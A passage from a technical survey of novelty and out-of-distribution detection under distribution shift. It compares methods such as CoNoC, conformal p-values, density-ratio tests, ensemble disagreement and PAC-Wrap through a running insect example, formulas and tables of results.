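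Fraud detection, which Liu and colleagues mentioned in 2018 as a case with a very small α, is doubtful for a second reason, since fraudsters tend to change their methods when the old ones stop working.

### A detector for shifted categories

Wald and Saria (2023), in *Birds of an Odd Feather*, allow the known categories to shift. Their motivating example is a Michigan hospital that turned off its sepsis warning tool at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic because it raised too many false alerts. The pandemic brought a new group of patients and also changed the mix of other patients. At first only people with urgent needs came, and patients with planned surgery returned later.

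Wald and Saria train a new detector on both samples instead of setting a threshold on an existing score. The detector h comes from a fixed family, such as all linear classifiers, and either flags an item or doesn't. Let b(h) be the share of clean items it flags and m(h) the share of deployment items it flags. Their rule is to

maximize m(h) subject to b(h) ≤ β

where β is a small cap that the user sets. Wald and Saria are not the first to use such a rule, since Blanchard and colleagues also maximized recall under a cap on false alarms. What is new is the treatment of shifted data.

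The insect example shows why the cap matters. Suppose the clean sample is 90% mayflies and 10% stoneflies, while the deployment sample is 45% mayflies, 45% stoneflies and 10% aliens. Suppose also that the detector family is so simple that a detector can flag either the aliens alone or the aliens and all the stoneflies. A common alternative to the capped rule is a domain discriminator, a classifier trained to tell the two samples apart. If the samples are equally large, flagging both groups assigns 72.5% of the items to the correct sample, while flagging only the aliens assigns 55% correctly. The discriminator therefore flags the stoneflies as novel too. With β at 1%, the capped rule cannot flag all the stoneflies, because they make up 10% of the clean sample, so it flags only the aliens.

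The rule follows from the detector's total error, which is the share of all deployment items that it gets wrong. If N(h) is the share of nominal deployment items it flags, a little algebra gives

total error = α − m(h) + 2(1 − α)·N(h)

A detector is good if it flags many deployment items but few nominal ones. The user can measure m(h) but not N(h), because the nominal deployment items have no labels. The user therefore has to use the clean share b(h) in place of N(h), which works only if the shift has not made the nominal items that h flags much more common.

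### Scarce unicorns

Wald and Saria prove that without some assumption about the shift, any learning algorithm has an expected error of at least 50% on some problem, even when a perfect detector exists. For example, suppose half the insects in a deployment sample are red and half are blue, and the clean sample contains neither color. The red insects could be a known species that has changed color and the blue ones a new species, or the reverse. Both cases produce the same data, and a detector that is right in one is wrong in the other.

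Wald and Saria call their assumption Scarcity of Unicorns, where a "unicorn" is a kind of item that is rare in the clean data. The assumption applies to every set of items that some detector in the family could flag and that has probability at most β under the clean distribution. For each such set, twice the difference between its probabilities under the clean distribution and the shifted nominal distribution must be at most εshift. If nominal items that were once rare became common, no one could distinguish them from aliens.

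In the example, stoneflies rise from 10% of the clean insects to 50% of the nominal deployment insects. A detector that could single out a tenth of the stoneflies would flag 1% of the clean items and 5% of the nominal deployment items, so εshift would be 8 points. In general, if no set of nominal items becomes more than ρ times as common after the shift, with ρ at least 2, then εshift is at most 2(ρ − 1)·β. A smaller cap β therefore makes the assumption easier to satisfy. At β = 0, the assumption requires only that every nominal item possible in deployment was also possible under the clean distribution.

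Mansouri and Ben-David use a related condition for positive-unlabeled learning when the labeled examples come from a shifted distribution. They require a bounded weight ratio, which limits how underrepresented any kind of positive item can be among the labeled examples. Without this limit, the learner might see only a single labeled example, which is too little to learn from.

### What the theorem bounds

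Let ĥ be the detector that the rule chooses, h* the detector in the family with the smallest total error, and n0 and nm the sizes of the two samples. Wald and Saria prove that with probability at least 1 − 4δ

error(ĥ) ≤ error(h*) + 4·εshift + 2·(β − b(h*)) + C0 + Cm + √(2·ln(1/δ))·(1/√n0 + 1/√nm)

C0 and Cm are the Rademacher complexities of the detector family for the two samples. They measure how well the family's detectors can fit random labels. The cap must be at least b(h*) + C0/2 + √(ln(1/δ)/(2·n0)) so that h* is not excluded by chance.

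The proof compares ĥ with h*. Because h* satisfies the cap with high probability, ĥ flags at least as many deployment items as h*, apart from sampling error. The cap limits how many clean items ĥ flags, and the assumption then limits how many shifted nominal items it flags. This last step has a small gap because the cap applies to the clean sample. The true share of clean items that ĥ flags can be slightly above β, and the assumption needs to hold at that higher value.

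This bound is on total error, not recall, and the difference is large when aliens are rare. At α = 0.1, a detector that never flags anything has a total error of only 10%. With 100,000 items in each sample and an overall failure probability of 5%, the sampling terms and the smallest allowed gap between β and b(h*) add up to 2.8 points of total error, ignoring the complexity terms. All of that error could fall on the aliens, so a detector could satisfy the bound and still miss 28% of them. An εshift of one point adds another 4 points, or up to another 40% of the aliens.

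The user also has to choose β. If it is too low, the rule can't find the aliens, and if it is too high, the rule lets shifted nominal items through. The ideal value is b(h*), which is zero if aliens and nominal items do not overlap. Otherwise, the user has to estimate it from domain knowledge. For εshift, Wald and Saria suggest using data from a second hospital where no new patient group has appeared. The shift between the two hospitals is an upper limit on εshift, provided the shift of interest is no larger.

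### The experiments

Solving the rule directly worked poorly. Pushing the detector to flag as many deployment items as possible made it overfit, since most of them are nominal. The practical algorithm, CoNoC, instead minimizes the number of clean items flagged while requiring the detector to flag at least a given share of the deployment sample. It repeats this for several shares, then picks the detector that flags the most held-out deployment items while flagging under 1% of held-out clean items.

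Wald and Saria tested CoNoC on intensive-care records from MIMIC-III, categorized by condition, such as pneumonia, and on gene activity in mouse cells from Tabula Muris, categorized by cell type. One category served as the alien. For every other category, they put a random share of the items, between 10% and 100%, in the clean sample and the rest in the deployment sample. The learner never saw the category labels.

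The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AU-ROC), averaged over the individual runs. AU-ROC is the probability that a random alien gets a higher score than a random nominal item, so guessing gives 0.5. The two baselines were the domain discriminator and a propensity method, which reweights clean items by their estimated chance of being in the clean sample.

| Method | MIMIC-III, 15 runs | Tabula Muris, 8 runs |
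|---|---|---|
| Domain discriminator | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Propensity weighting | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| CoNoC | 0.84 | 0.90 |

CoNoC had the highest AU-ROC in 12 of the 15 runs on MIMIC-III and 6 of the 8 on Tabula Muris, though the gains were modest. When Wald and Saria removed the shift, CoNoC did no better than the baselines.

The AU-ROC measures ranking, so these results don't show whether CoNoC catches a chosen share of aliens. CoNoC estimates the alien fraction as the share of held-out deployment items it flags, and the error in that estimate gives some indication. According to the supplement, the average error was 44% of the true value on MIMIC-III and 76% on Tabula Muris. Where the estimate is 44% too low, recall can be at most 56%. A user who needs 95% recall could not rely on the detector's own cutoff.

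### Larger models and graphs

The theorem is little use for large neural networks because a model family that can fit almost any labels has a large Rademacher complexity. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (Chaudhari, Wald and Saria, 2025) studies this case using linear models with more parameters than training items. It assumes that some detector perfectly separates aliens from nominal items. Under that assumption, a domain discriminator would also succeed with unlimited data and a rich enough family.

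With limited data, the discriminator can do worse than guessing. Chaudhari and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with bell-shaped data, it ranks aliens worse than chance with high probability, while a version of the constrained rule reaches an AU-ROC above 0.9. Among other conditions, the result requires aliens to be rare, with a fraction below about 0.2% when the sample sizes are equal. For practical use, they built CoLOR, which trains one network with a separate output for each candidate alien share, so the user doesn't have to train a new model for every value. They report that it clearly outperformed existing methods on shifted image and text data.

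*Novel Node Category Detection Under Subpopulation Shift* (Chung, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2024) applies the constrained rule to graphs, where items are nodes joined by links, such as products bought together or papers that cite one another. Its method, RECO-SLIP, adds a second training goal that gives linked nodes similar internal representations and unlinked nodes different ones, which makes sense if links mostly join nodes of the same category. RECO-SLIP applies this goal only to deployment nodes with low novelty scores, where the detector is least reliable at finding aliens.

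Chung and colleagues tested it on five graphs and created the shift artificially in four of them. The fifth contains robotics-related papers. Its clean sample is the papers from before 2007, and the new category is one that first appeared in 2007.

| Graph | Domain discriminator | Constrained rule alone | RECO-SLIP | Trained with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (citations) | 0.705 | 0.755 | 0.770 | 0.953 |
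| CiteSeer (citations) | 0.717 | 0.714 | 0.745 | 0.864 |
| Computers (products) | 0.877 | 0.946 | 0.948 | 0.986 |
| Photo (products) | 0.671 | 0.795 | 0.810 | 0.985 |
| Robotics papers | 0.628 | 0.703 | 0.710 | 0.847 |

Most of the improvement in AU-ROC came from the constrained rule, except on CiteSeer. The advantage shrank as the shift became weaker, and with no shift, a method designed for unshifted graphs ranked first on average. On two of the graphs, no setting kept the share of clean nodes that were flagged below 1%, so Chung and colleagues raised the cap to 5%. They prove no new guarantee, and the 2023 theorem does not carry over directly because it assumes the items are independent, and linked nodes are not.

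## Guarantees from other data or on other errors

Suppose the scientist has 10,000 insects of known species and 10,000 unlabeled insects from the river, 10% of them aliens. She uses the bell-curve detector with mean scores 2 apart and accepts a 5% chance that a guarantee fails. With these samples, Theorem 1 has a margin of 28 percentage points and guarantees at most 72% recall. If she sets q to 5%, her actual recall will probably be much closer to 95%, but the theorem guarantees only 67%.

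Other methods could make better use of her 20,000 insects, depending on which error worries her and how much an expert can label. Most don't require her to know α.

### Capping false alarms with clean data

Conformal outlier detection uses only the clean sample. For each new item, the user counts the clean items that score at least as high, adds one, and divides by n + 1, where n is the number of clean items. The result is a p-value, and the system raises an alarm if it is at most β, the user's cap on the false alarm rate. If the new item is nominal and the detector did not train on the clean sample, its score is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 possible ranks among the clean scores, so the probability of a false alarm is at most β, whatever the detector and the score distribution. With 10,000 clean insects and β at 5%, the system raises an alarm when at most 499 of them score at least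 as high as the new one.

The 5% false alarm rate is an average over possible clean samples. For any one sample of 10,000, the rate typically differs from 5% by about 0.2 points. The threshold is close to 1.645, as in the first bell-curve example, so recall is again about 64%.

The method also assumes that the clean sample contains no aliens. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, study what happens when a few have slipped in. If the sample contains c nominal items and a aliens, they prove that the probability of a false alarm is at most

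β − (a/(c + 1)) · (1 − β − S)

where S is the expected share of those aliens that score at or below the threshold. Aliens usually score higher than nominal items, so S is less than 1 − β and the false alarm rate falls below the cap. For example, if 500 of the scientist's 10,000 clean insects are really aliens, they push the threshold up to about 1.95. The false alarm rate drops to 2.5%, and recall drops from 64% to 52%.

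If aliens tended to score lower than nominal items, contamination could push the false alarm rate above the cap. Bashari and colleagues consider this unlikely when the detector is fairly accurate and there is no adversary. Contamination made the test too cautious on all nine of their data sets. To recover the lost recall, they have an expert label a limited number, such as 50, of the highest-scoring items in the sample, and remove only the aliens. Removing the highest-scoring items without labeling them would also discard nominal items and could push the false alarm rate above the cap.

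Contamination also moves the recall threshold in a safe direction, but it causes more false alarms. A few aliens in the clean sample make F̂0 too low at the threshold, so Algorithm 1 subtracts too little and overestimates the miss rate. In the scientist's case, with unlimited data and q at 5%, a clean sample with 1% aliens would lower the threshold from 0.355 to about −0.21. Recall would rise from 95% to almost 99%, and false alarms would rise from 36% to 58%.

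### Capping false alarms with deployment data

A clean sample can also go out of date when the known categories shift. The preprint *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) sets the threshold on recent deployment scores instead. False alarms can't outnumber alarms, so the false alarm rate is at most the share of deployment items that raise an alarm, divided by 1 − α. If the user flags at most a share β(1 − α') of the deployment items, with α' ≥ α, the false alarm rate is at most β however the known categories have shifted.

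This guarantee and the recall guarantee both need an upper bound on α and use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality to allow for sampling error. Setting α' too high causes extra false alarms with Algorithm 1 but lowers recall with Balachandran's method.

The rule limits recall severely when aliens are common. With β at 5% and α' at 10%, the scientist may flag 4.5% of the deployment insects, and sampling error reduces this to 3.1%. Since 10% of the insects are aliens, no detector could catch more than 31% of them under this rule. Her detector would catch 27%, with a false alarm rate of only 0.5%. The rule leaves most of its false alarm allowance unused because it must account for the possibility that every alarm is false.

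Balachandran also proposes estimating α' from the data. This version relies on a condition that unlabeled data cannot confirm, which is consistent with the 2010 proof that no useful upper bound exists without assumptions. In the experiments, it kept false alarms under a 10% cap in all 1,695 test settings where the nominal data had drifted. Its median recall was 67% of that achieved by a threshold set with the right labels.

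### Choosing the detector with both samples

Different detectors can meet the same cap on false alarms. A detector trained only on clean data flags items from regions where clean items are rare, which is the best choice only if aliens are spread evenly over the range of clean items. Blanchard and colleagues use the deployment sample to look for the detector that catches the most aliens under the cap.

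Their argument starts from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics. Among all detectors with a given false alarm rate, the one with the highest recall flags the items where fa(x)/f0(x) is largest, where fa and f0 are the densities of aliens and nominal items. The scientist can't estimate fa directly, but she can estimate fm, the density of deployment items, and the two ratios are related by

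fm(x)/f0(x) = (1 − α) + α · fa(x)/f0(x)

If α is above zero, the left side rises exactly when fa/f0 rises, so ranking items by either ratio gives the same order. The best test of clean against deployment data is therefore also the best test of clean against alien data. The user can train a classifier to separate the two samples and set its cutoff on clean items without using α.

In the bell-curve example, fa/f0 is 1, 7.4 and 54.6 at scores of 1, 2 and 3. The deployment ratio at those scores is 1, 1.64 and 6.36 when α is 0.1, and 1, 1.06 and 1.54 when α is 0.01. The order is always the same, but when aliens are rare, the ratios are so close together that sampling noise can easily reverse their estimated order.

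So α matters for accuracy even though the user doesn't have to supply it. Suppose a detector flags d fewer deployment items, as a share of the sample, than the best detector under the cap, and its false alarm rate exceeds the cap by e. Blanchard and colleagues prove that its recall falls short of the best possible by at most

(d + (1 − α)·e) / α

With 10,000 items, every detector's flagged share can be within about 1.5 points of the truth in both samples at best. Even then, d and e can each reach 3 points, and at α = 0.1, recall could be 57 points below the best. The best detector in this example has 64% recall at 5% false alarms, so the guarantee barely limits how low recall can be. The cap on false alarms still holds to within 3 points.

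Their general theorem covers any family of detectors with a finite VC dimension but leaves its constants unspecified. The procedure they analyzed is computationally infeasible and the bounds tend to be too loose, so they used a different detector in their experiments. It divided a smoothed density estimate of the deployment sample by one of the clean sample. They compared it with a detector that used only the clean density.

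They ran both on 18 benchmark data sets and tested them on deployment items not used in training. The ratio had the higher AU-ROC on 14 data sets when half of the deployment sample was alien, but on only 7 when 10% was. On the Splice data set, the clean-only detector scored 0.415, worse than guessing, while the ratio scored 0.935 with 50% aliens and 0.630 with 10%. On Thyroid, the clean-only detector scored 0.985, and the ratio scored 0.786 with 10% aliens. Some of these deployment samples contained fewer than ten aliens, so the scientist's thousand should give better results.

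With no aliens, the two samples have the same distribution and the ratio does no better than guessing. Blanchard and colleagues therefore also tried adding artificial items to the deployment sample, spread uniformly over the data's range. When there are few real aliens, the artificial ones make the method behave like the clean-only detector. This version had the best average rank with 10% and 20% aliens.

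### Feeding a learned score to the recall algorithm

Neural networks can also learn from both samples, but a network that is free to memorize the deployment sample will separate nominal deployment items from clean ones as well. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2022), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, avoid this by stopping the training early. Their method has four steps:

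1. Train a classifier on the clean sample and make several copies of it, three in most experiments.
2. For each copy, give every deployment item the same false label, chosen from the known categories. One copy might get "mayfly" for the whole deployment sample, and another "stonefly".
3. Continue training each copy on the correctly labeled clean items and the falsely labeled deployment items, and stop when accuracy on held-out clean items starts to fall.
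4. Score a new item by how much the copies disagree about its category.

The copies learn the false labels for aliens quickly, because no clean items contradict them. Nominal deployment items resemble clean items with correct labels, so the copies learn the false labels for nominal items only later in training. If training stops between these two points, the copies should agree on nominal items and disagree on aliens. Țifrea and colleagues prove that such a stopping time exists for a small network and data in well-separated clusters of similar size.

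They tested the method on CIFAR-10, with five of the ten categories as aliens and a deployment sample that was half alien. At the threshold with 95% recall, the false alarm rate was 43%, compared with 61% for an ordinary ensemble that ignored the deployment sample. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, the rates were 59% and 65%. They found these thresholds using the true labels of the test items. A user without labels would need another way to set the threshold, and for this they point to the 2018 algorithm of Liu and colleagues.

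The disagreement score can replace the Isolation Forest score in Algorithm 1, but the items used to train the copies can't also be used to set the threshold. Otherwise F̂0 would be too high, as it is when an Isolation Forest scores its own training items. F̂m would also be too low, because the copies are trained to disagree on the deployment items. Both errors raise the threshold and reduce recall.

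The scientist therefore has to split her data. If she trains on half of each sample and sets the threshold on the other half, the margin grows from 28 to 40 points and the highest recall she can guarantee falls from 72% to 60%. Training on a tenth widens the margin by less than 2 points, but leaves only about 100 aliens to learn from. She could also train on one season's catch and set the threshold on the next, even if the two catches had different mixes of aliens, but she would still have to split the clean insects.

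### Paying for labeled aliens

*PAC-Wrap* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the user has some labeled aliens as well as clean items. It works with any detector that gives scores, and it can bound both the miss rate and the false alarm rate.

To limit the miss rate to η with failure probability δ, the user scores n labeled aliens that the detector did not train on. The user then uses the binomial distribution to find the largest k for which the chance of k or fewer misses would be at most δ if each alien were missed independently with probability η. The threshold is the highest score with at most k labeled aliens below it.

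This works because the threshold can be too high only if the sample contains unusually few low-scoring aliens. Let t be the score below which a share η of all aliens fall. The number of labeled aliens below t is binomial. The chosen threshold exceeds t only when that number is k or less, which happens with probability at most δ.

With labels, the user can count the low-scoring aliens instead of estimating their number by subtraction, so setting the threshold doesn't require α. α affects only how many items an expert must label to find enough aliens. If the scientist's expert labels all 10,000 deployment insects, about 1,000 will be aliens. To guarantee 95% recall with 95% probability, the threshold can miss at most 38 of them, and the false alarm rate will be around 41%, compared with 36% at the exact threshold.

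The guarantee itself needs far fewer labels. Li and colleagues note that the minimum for η = δ = 0.05 is 59 aliens, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05, and the threshold must then catch all of them. At α = 0.1, an expert would find that many among about 590 insects. To guarantee the same 95% recall without labels, Theorem 1 with q = ε = 0.025 needs 1.26 million items in each sample. With only 59 aliens, the false alarm rate would typically be around 60%, so the additional labels are worth having.

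This comparison weakens the case for the unlabeled method whenever an expert can recognize aliens. Liu and colleagues suggest inspecting some deployment items to choose a value for α, but anyone who does that can use the same labels to set the threshold directly. The unlabeled method is more useful when nobody can tell which items are alien, or when aliens are so rare that finding 59 of them takes too much labeling. At α = 0.001, finding them would take about 59,000 labels, although Theorem 1 would need far more unlabeled items.

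The labeled aliens must be a random sample of all aliens, so the expert can't label only the insects that raised an alarm. The guarantee can also fail if the aliens change after the expert labels them, which Li and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

The same calculation on clean items gives a threshold that limits false alarms. With 10,000 clean insects and a 5% limit, about 460 may score above the threshold. If this threshold is lower than the one for misses, any value between them satisfies both limits. If it is higher, the detector is too weak to satisfy both. The scientist's detector is too weak, since its threshold has to be below about 0.24 to catch enough aliens and above about 1.68 to keep false alarms within the limit.

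In that case Li and colleagues raise both limits by 10 percentage points at a time until one threshold satisfies them. The bell-curve detector can't get both errors below 16%, so the procedure would start at 5%, move to 15% and stop at 25%. With a neural network detector on three real data sets, it stopped at 15%, 25% and 35%. Their proof treats the final limit as fixed in advance, although the procedure chooses it after looking at the data. A strict version would have to divide δ among the limits it tries.

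They checked the separate bounds on misses and false alarms by simulation, with η and δ both set to 5%. They pooled the calibration and test data to compute the true error rates on the whole pool, and drew a new calibration set from it in each of 4,000 trials. They tested two detectors, Isolation Forest and Local Outlier Factor, on synthetic data and thyroid records, with three sizes of calibration set. An error rate should exceed 5% in at most 5% of trials, and every 95% confidence interval for that failure rate was below 5%. The intervals ranged from 2.0% to 4.8% on the synthetic data and from 0.6% to 3.7% on the thyroid data.

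Li and colleagues attribute the low failure rates on the thyroid data to its small calibration set. Part of the reason is probably that the allowed number of misses must be a whole number. The threshold may not miss any of 92 labeled aliens, which makes the true failure probability 0.9%, but it may miss one of 93, which raises the probability to almost exactly 5%.

PAC-Wrap was also compared with a conformal method that sets a separate threshold for each class and controls each error only on average. On images of handwritten digits, the conformal method's average false alarm and miss rates were 4.9% and 5.1%, near the 5% target. But in 300 trials, its false alarm rate exceeded 5% about 40% of the time and its miss rate about 56% of the time. PAC-Wrap exceeded 5% in fewer than 2.5% of trials for either error, but it left 35% of the items without a clear label, compared with 22% for the conformal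 method. A user who sets one threshold and keeps it for a whole season relies on a single sample, so a guarantee that holds only on average over many samples gives little assurance.

### The same insects under each method

The last column of the table gives results for 10,000 clean insects and 10,000 deployment insects, where 10% of the deployment insects are aliens and the mean scores of aliens and other insects differ by 2. Any cap on false alarms is 5%, and the recall target for PAC-Wrap is 95%. The learned-score row gives only the guarantee, because the quality of the learned score is unknown.

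| Method | Data | What it bounds | What the user must know about α | Result for the scientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | Clean and deployment samples | Misses | Its value, or an upper bound if the detector is admissible | Guaranteed recall of at most 72% |
| Algorithm 1 with a learned score | Both samples, each split in half | Misses | Same as above | Guaranteed recall of at most 60% |
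| Conformal p-value | Clean sample | False alarms, on average | Nothing | 5% false alarms and 64% recall, but she can't measure the recall |
| Balachandran's threshold | Deployment sample | False alarms | An upper bound | 0.5% false alarms and 27% recall |
| Test of clean against deployment data | Clean and deployment samples | False alarms, and the gap to the best recall under the cap | Only that it is above zero | At most 64% recall at the cap, with a guarantee up to 57 points lower |
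| PAC-Wrap, all deployment items labeled | Clean sample and about 1,000 labeled aliens | Misses, false alarms, or both if the detector is good enough | Nothing | Guaranteed recall of 95% with about 41% false alarms |
| PAC-Wrap, about 590 items labeled | Clean sample and 59 labeled aliens | Same as above | Nothing | Guaranteed recall of 95% with about 60% false alarms |
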